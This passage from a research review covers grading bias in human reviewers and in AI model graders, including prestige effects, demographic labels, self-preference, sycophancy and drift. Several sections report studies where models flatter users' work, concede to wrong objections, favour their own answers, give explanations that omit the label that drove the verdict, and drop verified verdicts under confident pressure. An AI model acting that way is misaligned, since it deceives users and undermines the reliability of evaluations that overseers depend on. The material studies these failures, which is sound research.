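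An older trial instead found that reviewers were more lenient in general when they knew who the author was. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, reports an experiment at the *American Economic Review* that randomly assigned papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Reviewers who did not know the author were more critical, and the acceptance rate was lower. Authors at top-ranked universities did about equally well under both systems, as did those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors at universities ranked just below the top, and those outside universities, did worse when reviewers couldn't see who they were. Laband, in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, quotes the economist Orley Ashenfelter, who had not expected the review system to affect which papers the journal published. He believed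 that the finding that it did led the journal's board to adopt double-blind review.

The largest effect comes from an experiment in which all the reviewers judged the same finance paper, so differences in quality can't explain it. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a paper written by two members of their team. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. The journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who accepted an anonymous invitation and then saw one author's name or none on the manuscript.

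| Author shown on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Early-career researcher | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |

Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name cut the odds of rejection to about a third, and Inoua's doubled them. The two named versions had an average rejection rate of 44%, close to the anonymous version's 48%. Here, names therefore mostly helped one author at the other's expense and added little leniency overall. However, few authors differ as much as these two, and an ordinary professor's name might have had almost no effect.

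Reviewers had nothing to gain from pleasing Smith, because he would not learn who they were. Huber and colleagues think reviewers more likely inferred quality from his reputation. The version under the laureate's name also got higher ratings on specific questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions.

In another version, the invitation named Inoua, as it would in ordinary single-blind review. Reviewers who accepted this invitation were more lenient than those who accepted an anonymous one, so Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. An experiment that reveals the author's name only after reviewers have agreed can therefore overstate an unknown author's disadvantage in practice.

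Other studies suggest that the effect varies. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior co-authors. The single-blind and double-blind lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%, but noise accounted for a large part of the difference. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* examined reviews of abstracts and found little evidence that reviewers favoured authors from prestigious countries or institutions.

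### Teachers who know something about the student

In *Bias in grading*, Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016) combined 20 experiments with a total of 1,935 graders. Each grader learned something about a student that was irrelevant to the work, such as the student's ethnic background, attractiveness or previous results. The groups' grades differed by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an essay from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. This is slightly larger than the effect that consequences for pay or careers have on appraisals at work.

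The researchers found no significant difference between types of information, or between primary school and university work. Teachers may therefore be sensitive to irrelevant information fairly generally, though 20 studies are too few to rule out moderate differences. A gap between groups doesn't show whether graders were generous to the favoured students or harsh to the others.

### University names and GPT-4o-mini

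*Prestige over merit* tested the effect of names on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, in the roles of journal editor and reviewer. The researchers took ten papers published in PNAS, a leading scientific journal, and attributed each to 40 invented people at each of four universities. These were Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states, which kept geography roughly constant. They ran each combination 50 times with each of five prompts, which produced 402,500 responses, including those to anonymous versions of the papers.

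Naming an author made the model's grading slightly more lenient. Quality scores rose by about 1.3% when the model acted as editor and 1.0% when it acted as reviewer. The share of reviews recommending rejection fell by 1.7 percentage points; the overall rate was 6.7%.

Prestige had a smaller effect. Compared with Harvard and Stanford, the less prestigious universities lowered the editor's scores by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, and raised rejection recommendations by 0.5 points. Together, these estimates imply that even authors at the less prestigious universities did slightly better than anonymous ones, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have been lenient towards named authors in general.

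Despite the 402,500 responses, the evidence for that general leniency is limited, because only 500 of the 80,500 responses to each prompt were anonymous. A difference of 1.7 percentage points in a group of 500 is eight or nine responses. The comparison between universities is stronger, because each side has 40,000 responses per prompt. But all the responses concern the same ten papers, and more repetitions can't show how the model would treat other papers.

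The editor's scores fell for less prestigious universities in every field, by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. This order fits the prediction that reputation matters more where quality is harder to judge. But each field had only three or four papers, so the order could just as well reflect those particular papers.

These effects are small, but names had little chance to change a decision in this experiment. The papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so probably few were close to the point of rejection, where harsher or more lenient grading matters most.

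Even with the names removed, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, although they had come out after its training data ended. Earlier drafts and press coverage had probably revealed the authors. For the anonymous condition, the researchers therefore changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name anyone.

### The same papers under different universities

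*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. The researchers attributed each paper in turn to eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then compared each model's ratings for every possible pair.

Most pairs got the same rating. On accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 15% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 6%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the figures were 25% and 7%. The largest Llama model gave identical ratings 97% of the time.

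The researchers also calculated a finer "soft" rating for seven of the models, using the probability the model assigned to each possible score. If a model assigns a 70% probability to a 6 and 30% to a 7, its soft rating is 6.3. A more prestigious university might raise that to 6.35 while the final rating stays at 6. On the soft ratings, the largest Llama model favoured the highly ranked university in 57% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 28%.

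Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid bias has hidden this preference without removing it. The soft ratings don't establish that, because rounding to whole numbers hides small differences whatever their cause. A difference of 0.01 also counts as a win, just as a difference of one point does, so the results show that the preference is consistent but not that it is large. Testing the explanation would require versions of the same models from before that training.

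The affiliations also differed in more than prestige. The lower-ranked group included the University of Lagos in Nigeria and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, and the invented authors had names typical of each country. A lower rating could therefore reflect the country or the name as well as the university. The American pairs in *Prestige over merit* avoid this problem, and the prestige effect there was small.

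An author's career had a clearer effect. Each of the nine models rated a paper higher in at least a fifth of comparisons when its author had 100 publications at leading venues instead of none, and the reverse was rare. Most also rated papers higher when the author was a senior researcher instead of an undergraduate. Because every comparison was between named authors, the results don't show whether a successful career raised ratings or the lack of one lowered them. All nine models were public before the ICLR 2025 submission deadline, so current models may behave differently.

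### When need outweighs reputation

Models do not always favour people of higher status. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. This was not a grading task, but one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was fairly recent.

In a pilot, the models judged requests one at a time and approved all of them, regardless of the requester's country. The researchers then made each model choose between a person from a richer region (the "Global North") and a person from a poorer one (the "Global South"). Averaged over both orders of presentation, GPT-4o chose the person from the Global South 75% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87%. Two small models, Gemma and Llama, did so only 15% and 30% of the time.

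The large models responded mostly to national income. They strongly favoured people from low-income countries, but their preference for the Global South was weak or absent when the two people's countries were equally rich. They also did not simply favour seniority. When choosing between people at different career stages, GPT-4o picked the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions.

These models could have been helping whoever seemed to need access most, which makes sense when sharing a scarce dataset but not when grading a paper. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that prestigious universities raise ratings. They show that a grader can look neutral when it judges people one at a time and still have strong preferences when it has to choose between them. A model that treats all writers the same by passing every essay might still favour some of them when it ranks their work.

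### Gender and ethnicity

The evidence on gender bias among human reviewers is mixed. At WSDM, having a female author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 0.78, but the difference could have been due to chance. When Tomkins and colleagues combined their result with those of earlier experiments, the disadvantage for women became statistically significant. Blank found that hiding names affected men and women about equally. *Prestige over merit* cites an analysis of 145 journals that found no systematic disadvantage for women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions.

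GPT-4o-mini showed little bias by gender or race, with average effects on scores of 0.3% or less. Gender mattered more in combination with university prestige. Women fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in its quality scores and 1.6 percentage points in its rejection recommendations. This result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black authors showed the opposite pattern in rejection recommendations, with relatively more rejections at Harvard and Stanford, but that result was not significant after the correction.

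Most comparisons in the nine-model study were ties. When the ratings differed, the direction of the gender effect depended on the model. Mistral Small more often gave the higher rating to a woman, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite tended to rate men higher in some conditions.

Models may hold stereotypes that barely affect their grades. *Prestige over merit* also had GPT-4.1-nano, another OpenAI model, invent CVs for the same names and universities. In those CVs, 55% of the men and 31% of the women had tenure. Among full-time teaching staff in the US, the real figures are 54% and 41%, so the model exaggerated the gap.

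The researchers suggest that developers have trained models to avoid bias by gender and race but not by institution. That would explain why prestige had the more consistent effect, but they didn't test this explanation. The models may also treat an author's university as more relevant to the quality of research than the author's gender.

### Labels that change the verdict

*The Judge Who Never Admits* used more explicit information. Six models chose the better of two responses labelled with details of their supposed origin or author, then chose again with the labels swapped. The table shows results for four of the models on 100 pairs of creative texts. A value of 16 in the first column means the model chose the first text 16 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped.

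| Grader | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated | Older over younger author | Male over female | Black over white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 15 | −2 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 29 | −6 | 4 |

Gender and ethnicity had small effects that varied in direction, and with 100 pairs, many of these effects amount to only a few changed verdicts. Education and dates had much larger effects. Expertise also helped, and on factual questions GPT-4o favoured an answer from an "expert" over one from an unknown source by 18 points, compared with 7 points for an answer from an unspecified human.

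The average effect across all labels was about 23 points for creative writing and 18 for factual answers. This again fits the idea that graders rely more on who the author is when quality is hard to judge, and this evidence covers six models instead of a few papers.

Labels probably affect ordinary grading less than these experiments suggest. A real essay rarely comes with a statement that its author is uneducated, and a model could take such a conspicuous statement as a hint about what to consider. The model also has to choose one of two texts, so a label can decide the result when they are almost equally good. This format also cannot measure general leniency, because every gain for one text is a loss for the other. All six models are now old, and even the two most stable, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed some of their verdicts.

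### Explanations that leave out the label

The models also had to give a short reason for each choice, and these reasons usually didn't mention the label. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts shifted by 71 points with the date, but none of its explanations mentioned the date. The author's age affected all six models' choices between those texts, yet no model ever mentioned it.

Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B were exceptions on factual questions. Qwen mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and the date in 57%; the corresponding figures for Gemma were 58% and 46%. On creative texts, Qwen mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations, even though swapping that label shifted its choices by 74 points.

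A grader can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdict. On factual questions, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but swapping that label changed its choices by only 3 points. Someone who audits a grader by reading its explanations would worry about ethnicity and miss how education affected its choices on the creative texts.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that some models referred to affiliation more openly in written reviews. Gemini listed a University of Lagos affiliation as a minor concern because of possible limits on resources, and another review called authorship from Carnegie Mellon University a good sign. Such remarks are useful evidence that affiliation affected a review, but it may also have affected reviews that don't mention it.

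### When the grader wrote the work

A model grader may also judge answers that it wrote itself. Self-preference is a tendency to score its own output, or that of related models, above equally good work. It is hard to measure because the quality of the answers has to be established separately. A model that gives its own answers the highest scores may have written the best ones. Scoring them higher than people do isn't proof of self-preference either, since the model may be lenient towards all answers.

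Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with both problems by using human scores and comparing how a model treats its own answers with how it treats others. In a simplified form, their method assumes that

$$\text{model's score}=\delta+\beta\times\text{human score}+\gamma\times\text{own}+\lambda\times\text{relative}.$$

Here δ is the model's general leniency, and β is how strongly its scores respond to quality as people judge it. "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "relative" is 1 if another model from the same family wrote it. Self-preference is γ, the extra score the grader gives its own work after the other terms account for quality and leniency.

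Suppose δ is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate the grader's own answer and an unrelated model's answer both at 0.5, the grader gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. If people rated its own answer only 0.2, the grader would give it 0.41, almost the same as the other model's better answer. The grader would look impartial because its favouritism made up for the lower quality of its answer.

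Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and grade all the answers. Three trained people also scored each answer. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral graders did not.

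The self-preference the researchers measured was small, but it could decide whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o ranked higher on a leaderboard. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the two models differed by only 0.02, about the size of the self-preference.

As in the WSDM trial, noise in the measure of quality could make the favouritism look larger than it is. The three people often disagreed about imperfect work, so their average score may not reflect some real advantages of a model's own answers. The results were similar when models from other families supplied the quality scores, which makes this explanation less likely. But a grader may also favour the style of its own answers in a way that neither people nor other models do.

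Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a related method that can estimate self-preference and general leniency while also comparing the models being graded. It treats leniency as an effect of the grader, and self-preference as an extra effect of particular pairings of grader and author. They demonstrate it only on simulated data, so their results are not evidence that real AI graders favor their own work.

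### Visible and hidden model names

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, tested newer graders, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In January 2026, they had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score the answers from 1 to 10. The models graded the same answers with the writers' names shown and with them hidden. Each condition had 55,440 judgments, excluding the scores that models gave their own answers.

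Visible names raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others. This looks more like graders shifting favour from some models to others than leniency towards every named model. Names still affected at least some grades given by models much newer than GPT-4o-mini, though the authors here were AI systems rather than people.

Even with the names hidden, most of the models also scored their own answers higher than the other models scored them. Margalit and colleagues do not attribute all of this to favouritism. A lenient grader that gives every answer a 9 will score its own answers above the 8 they get from stricter graders. The graders differed markedly in severity, so the gap between a model's own score and the scores from other models mixes general leniency with self-preference.

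Self-scores were nonetheless less informative than scores from other models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, scores from other models had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of correct answers, while self-scores had a correlation of 0.54. Equal leniency by every grader could not cause that difference, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Differences in severity between graders could cause some of it, because each model's self-score comes from a different grader.

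Self-preference probably doesn't come from a general preference for AI writing. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, the models preferred a text when its label said that a human had written it instead of an AI. GPT-4o was one of these models, and it also favoured its own answers in *Play Favorites*. A likely explanation is that a model's answers have the qualities it rewards when grading, so it can favour them without identifying them as its own. If so, hiding the names would do little to remove self-preference, although it would still prevent a competitor's reputation from affecting the grade.

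## Do rapport, flattery and pressure raise the grade?

Models tend to move towards the verdict that someone else states or seems to want, whether it is harsher or kinder, so the tendency looks more like agreement than generosity. An author who pushes for a higher grade may still get one. But most of the experiments had models answer factual questions or comment on a text, and only a few had them grade work.

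### Liking and appeals among human graders

Managers often give higher ratings to subordinates they like. This could be favouritism, but good work also makes a subordinate easier to like. Exams offer somewhat clearer evidence. When New York's teachers marked other schools' papers at central sites, they almost stopped raising scores that were just below a cutoff.

An appeal openly pressures a grader to raise a grade. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) cites a private course that helps candidates appeal their results in Brazil's bar exam. By the course's own count, 41% of the appeals it filed for one sitting succeeded. Many of these may have corrected real mistakes, since examiners marking many scripts get tired and misread handwriting.

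Appeals can also raise the average grade without any leniency, because hardly anyone appeals against a mark that is too high. Suppose examiners mark 100 papers 5 points too low and another 100 papers 5 points too high. If everyone in the first group wins an appeal and no one in the second group appeals, the average rises by 2.5 points.

The same problem affects appeals against model graders. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) describes a course that used language models for both grading and appeals. Students appealed 185 of about 850 papers, and 137 of the appeals (74%) changed the grade. The average grade of the appealed papers rose from 21.6 to 34.4, which is about 17 points for each paper whose grade changed. Some students had received no credit for partly correct answers, so the first grades were probably too low. But the reviewers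 also adjusted grades to reflect effort, which is closer to leniency. Regrading the same papers without the students' complaints would have shown how much the complaints added.

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers rescored rejected papers after they were revised based on the first reviews. Scores rose by 0.36 points for 35 human-written papers and by 0.30 for 22 model-written ones. The reviewers may have been rewarding better work. Chance probably contributed too, because unusually low scores tend to rise in a second round of reviews. Testing persuasion would require giving the reviewers a rebuttal while leaving the paper unchanged.

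### Feedback on work the user likes or wrote

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published SycophancyEval, a test in which models are, among other tasks, asked for feedback on a text with and without a remark from the user, such as that they really like it or that they wrote it. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) lists the texts as maths solutions, arguments and poems. Sharma's group found that models gave more favourable feedback when users claimed the work as their own.

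Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the feedback given with each remark more positive than the feedback given without it. Ties are excluded, so 50% means no effect. The last column shows the results when GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

| User's remark | Default model | Told to be objective |
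|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 95% | 65% |
| "I wrote" | 80% | 64% |
| "I did not write" | 46% | 48% |
| "I really dislike" | 2% | 7% |

The third remark is a control. It is about as long as the others and also mentions authorship, but it hardly changed the feedback, so an extra sentence alone can't explain the results. With the fourth remark, the model became more critical of nearly every text the user disliked, so it was not simply generous.

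The effect of saying "I wrote" is closer to leniency, because the user has not given an opinion. But the model may infer that people like their own work, and then agree with them.

These percentages show how consistently the feedback changed, not by how much, so a slightly kinder phrase counts as much as a reversed judgment. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that tone alone can make a response look sycophantic. A model rewrote people's replies to users in a more receptive style but kept the conclusion, such as "You're in the wrong", and the rewritten replies scored substantially higher on measures of social sycophancy. Kinder feedback is only indirect evidence of a higher grade, because a teacher can write a warm comment under a failing mark.

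The instruction to be objective weakened the effect but did not remove it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that prompts against sycophancy made feedback less positive on average, which is an improvement only where the earlier praise was undeserved.

One likely cause is that developers tune models on people's approval. In a separate experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed policy questions with different versions of the model. They rated their satisfaction at 4.41 out of 5 with the default version and 3.76 with the objective one. However, versions instructed to be more sycophantic got no better ratings than the default.

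*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences between responses, the kind of data developers use to tune models. People somewhat more often preferred responses that validated the user, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Such data could teach a model to agree in certain situations without teaching it to flatter everyone.

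### When the user disputes the answer

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tests model graders on answers that flatter the grader, plead hardship or appeal to fairness, and concludes that such rhetoric can bias the scores. Apart from direct tests like this, the best evidence on pressure comes from models that have to defend an answer they have already given.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed each one a different answer from another model. Exactly one of the two answers was correct, and about half the time it was the original. The other model's answer appeared either as an objection from the user or in a new session, where the model compared the two answers side by side. The table gives averages across the eight models.

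| How the objection appeared | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 56% | 31% |
| User's message, with full reasoning | 66% | 45% |
| User's formal message, answer only | 32% | 16% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 65% | 43% |
| "The answer should be C." | 93% | 76% |

The first two rows contain the same reasoning, so the models gave in more often because a user presented it in a conversation. The only exception was GPT-4o mini, which accepted more objections in the side-by-side comparison.

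The flat assertion in the last row persuaded the models most, although it contained no argument. Kim and Khashabi suggest it worked because it was casual and assertive. But the formal messages also told the models to consider their earlier analysis, which may have encouraged them to keep their original answers. A model could also read "The answer should be C" as a correction from someone with the answer key.

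The models' log-odds of accepting an objection were about two higher when it was flatly asserted than when it was presented in the side-by-side comparison, whether or not the objection was correct. The gap in log-odds between correct and wrong objections did not shrink, so the flat assertion seems to have made the models more willing to agree without making them worse at telling right from wrong. This estimate is rough because it averages over models that behaved very differently. GPT-4.1 accepted 47% of the wrong objections when they were flatly asserted, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98%.

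Some of the concessions were reasonable. When another model scored the reasoning on both sides, successful objections were on average slightly better argued than the original answers, and unsuccessful ones were worse argued.

A student who tells a grader "this should be a B" exerts much the same pressure. But this experiment tested pressure on the models' own answers rather than on grades they had given to someone else, and each question had one correct answer. An essay mark may be easier to change, since the grader can usually find some reason to move it by a point.

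Repeated pressure has also been a problem for newer models. Naveed and Fain report that when users kept pushing wrong answers to factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini finished with 60% correct by default and 82% when told to be objective. Most answer changes came in the first few turns. The measured size of the problem can depend on which model scores the replies. *FIGS* (2026) challenged a model's factual answers with rebuttals in 400 cases and had two models check the same replies for sycophancy. GPT-4o flagged 93 and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40. GPT-4o often marked replies wrong only because their wording differed from the reference answer.

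Graders can also put pressure on each other. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) had a lenient model grader score Korean essays, then reconsider its scores after reading a strict grader's criticism. The paper reports a downward bias in such panels, the opposite of what a generally generous grader would produce. However, the instructions told the lenient grader to lower any high score it had given without evidence, so they may account for some of the decline.

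### Whose opinion is it?

The fourth prediction was that a grader would be more generous to the user's own work than to someone else's. Experiments on factual questions offer some support. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models chose that answer 64% of the time on average. They agreed less often when the prompt said "They believe" instead of "I believe".

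To see how this happens, Wang and colleagues estimated which answer Llama 3.1 8B would give if it stopped after each of its layers. When the prompt contained no user opinion, the model came to prefer the correct answer in the later layers. When the prompt did contain one, that preference never became strong, and from about the nineteenth layer the model favored the user's answer over the correct one. Some of the seven models' agreement with users may be guessing, since several were old and probably didn't know many of the answers.

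*Check My Work?* (2025) tested five models in a simulated classroom. They were more likely to answer correctly when a student suggested the correct answer, and much less likely when the student suggested a wrong one. The models were answering questions rather than grading, but if graders react the same way, confident students with wrong answers would benefit most.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, with 21 ways of phrasing an opinion. The phrasing with the largest effect presented a wrong answer as one that the user and the model shared, and reduced accuracy from 57% to 28%. Models may be especially likely to agree with a group they belong to, but the prompt also changed the question to "What do we think the answer is?" right after stating what "we" think, so a model that repeated the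 wrong answer was answering the literal question correctly.

Open pressure had little effect. Adding "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" or "I will be evaluating your response" changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points compared with the alternatives in the same category. Varying the stated importance of the answer made a difference of at most 4 points. However, these sentences discourage mistakes, unlike a student disputing a grade, who discourages an honest verdict.

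### Warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot responses in a friendlier style and trained five models on them. The models' error rates on questions about general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher than before. Most did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

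Training three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses did not consistently increase their errors, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, not the extra training. The rewritten replies in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* show that a friendly tone does not have to change a verdict, but training a model to adopt that tone can evidently change the content of its answers.

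Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user's feelings or relationship with the model. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap didn't change significantly when the user expressed closeness to the model, and it shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. Sadness therefore looks riskier than flattery, at least for warm models. But these models answered questions rather than graded work, and one sentence about closeness is a weak test of how a relationship would affect them.

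### Claims about the result

Brown and colleagues tested pressure on models that were actually grading. Their graders used tools, such as database queries, to inspect the work of AI agents, and then passed or failed it. Each grader judged the work once without interference, then again with a note that a domain expert had already reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. The table shows how many correct verdicts changed, across four graders combined.

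| Type of task | Correct passes that became fails | Correct fails that became passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Organising files | 50% | 18% |
| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Fixing software bugs | 21% | 36% |

Claims of failure were more effective than claims of success on four of the five sets of tasks. If the graders were only biased towards generosity, claims of success should have been more effective on all five. Brown and colleagues suggest that the software tasks may be the exception because many came with passing tests, which make it harder to persuade a grader that the work failed.

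The other differences don't necessarily mean that the graders were biased toward harshness, because rejecting each note takes different evidence. One definite fault is enough to reject the positive note, which said that the agent had met every requirement. To reject the negative note, which said that some requirements were unmet, a grader has to be sure that it hasn't missed a fault.

A strict reading of the requirements can also turn a pass into a fail. In one web research task, the agent named the right Wikipedia page in a footnote but did not paste the link. The grader passed the answer in all three runs without the note, because the footnote implied the link, but failed it in all three runs with the note after looking at the same footnote.

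The wording of the claim also mattered. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which errors from a fixed list appeared in failed work. Brown and colleagues then measured how many of the errors it had not already marked were added after a note said they were present. The model added 62% of them when the note said the work "definitely" had the errors, 41% with "likely" and 22% with "possibly". It added 80% when the claim was attributed to a domain expert, compared with 38% when it was attributed to an earlier model grader. These notes all alleged faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether an expert's confident praise would be equally persuasive.

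An expert's influence may depend on whether the expert is the user or someone else. In the factual question experiments, users who called themselves experts were hardly more persuasive than others. But Seo and colleagues found that an outside expert was among the most persuasive sources for a wrong answer, and that another AI had less influence than other outside sources. An author who calls herself an expert may therefore gain less than one who mentions that her professor approved the draft.

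When a reviewer's note began "I only skimmed this quickly" and then suggested the opposite verdict, 11% of correct verdicts changed, compared with 31% for the confident expert. Some verdicts would have changed by chance anyway, so the note's true effect is probably smaller than 11%.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate grader without notes, giving the correct verdict 76% of the time, compared with 75% for Sonnet 4.6. When notes always contradicted the correct verdict, Opus fell to 47% and Sonnet only to 67%. In about three quarters of the verdicts that Opus wrongly changed, it had checked the work and reached the right conclusion before siding with the note. In one database task, Sonnet confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived but still gave the work a failing grade because it deferred to the expert.

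Some deference is sensible, since an expert may have noticed something the grader missed. The notes corrected some wrong verdicts, and about a third of those corrections followed a useful new check. But a grader that has verified the result itself should not change its verdict just because a stranger sounds confident.

### Grading after a long conversation

None of these experiments built rapport over many turns before the model gave a grade, or tested stored memory, which lets a chatbot recall earlier conversations with a user. Either could affect the grade a chatbot gives a student who has discussed the essay with it for weeks.

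A suitable experiment would use essays with trusted scores, many of them close to the pass mark. Before grading each essay, the model would have one of these conversations:

- a long, friendly conversation with the author
- an equally long but businesslike conversation with the author
- an equally long, friendly conversation with someone who then submits another person's essay
- no conversation.

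The conversations should follow fixed scripts and contain nothing about the essay or the author's ability. If rapport with the author makes the model lenient, marks should be highest after the first conversation. If marks rise equally after both friendly conversations, it is more likely that a friendly tone makes the model lenient toward any work. If marks rise equally after all three, the length of the conversation alone may be responsible.

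To test memory, the experimenters would start a new session and give the grader a short summary of the friendly or the businesslike conversation. The summaries should be equally long, so that only the relationship differs. In a final stage, the author could dispute the mark, with a valid objection for half of the essays and an invalid one for the rest. A neutral request to check the mark again would show how much the mark changes without pressure.

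The model should give a number as well as written comments, because a friendly conversation will probably make the comments warmer whether or not the mark changes. The experiment would usually need only 200 essays to detect an average increase of about 0.3 points, if the difference between two marks for the same essay has a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

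## Do grades drift upward over time?

Neither trained examiners nor model graders seem to become steadily more generous. Examiners' standards shift slightly in either direction during a marking season. A new version of a model can change marks by more than a tenth of the scale, but new versions are stricter about as often as they are more lenient. A long rise like the one in American college grades would need something that keeps favouring leniency, such as developers repeatedly choosing the grader that scores their own systems highest.

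### Examiners during a marking season

To measure drift, exam organisers repeatedly give examiners scripts that already have trusted marks and check whether the average difference between the examiners' marks and the trusted marks changes.

*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report for England's National Assessment Agency, used such checks from a 2008 national writing test. Average severity did not change significantly in most groups of markers. The exceptions were experienced and new markers on the shorter of two writing tasks. They started 0.4 and 0.9 marks below the trusted marks, respectively, and by the fifth check had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and half a mark, which brought them closer to the trusted marks.

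These markers knew someone was checking their work and that they could lose the job over poor marking, which probably kept them careful. The checks also removed poor markers. If the most severe markers left, the average mark could have risen without any individual marker becoming more lenient.

Individual examiners can also drift in opposite directions while the average stays stable. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that new markers, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate overall, but individual markers' accuracy varied significantly over time. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and found that raters drifted towards the mean, as they would if severe raters became more lenient and lenient ones stricter. Team leaders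 were passing on feedback about severity at the time, which may have contributed to the drift.

Drift across several years also appears to be small. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) studied three consecutive years of a test used in several American states. According to a summary by their employer, Measurement Incorporated, scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly more severe for short answers in English. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

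All of this evidence comes from trained examiners who had a marking scheme and supervisors. College teachers mostly set their own standards, which may change more easily.

### Earlier work in the same prompt

A model grader has no marking season, but users often put a whole batch of work into one prompt to save money. The model then writes each verdict after reading the other work and its own earlier verdicts. These could raise or lower the next mark. A brilliant essay may make an average one look worse, while an earlier high mark may pull the next one up.

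Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models grade 2,000 short science answers and rate 2,000 social media comments for harm. The models judged each item alone and in random batches of 25. Putting an item in a different random batch changed 11–22% of decisions, whereas rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models were steadier, changing 6–15%.

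The direction of the change depended on the model and the task. Qwen3-4B marked 43% of the science answers correct when it graded them one at a time and 34% in batches. GLM-4 also became stricter, going from 47% to 41%, while Gemma-4 went from 46% to 48%. Gemma-4 became much more lenient on the comments, flagging 49% as harmful when it read them one at a time and 31% in batches.

Xie and Alanwar edited batches midway through grading to find out what caused the changes. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the other texts changed 9–26%. Both the other texts and the model's earlier verdicts therefore affect its decisions.

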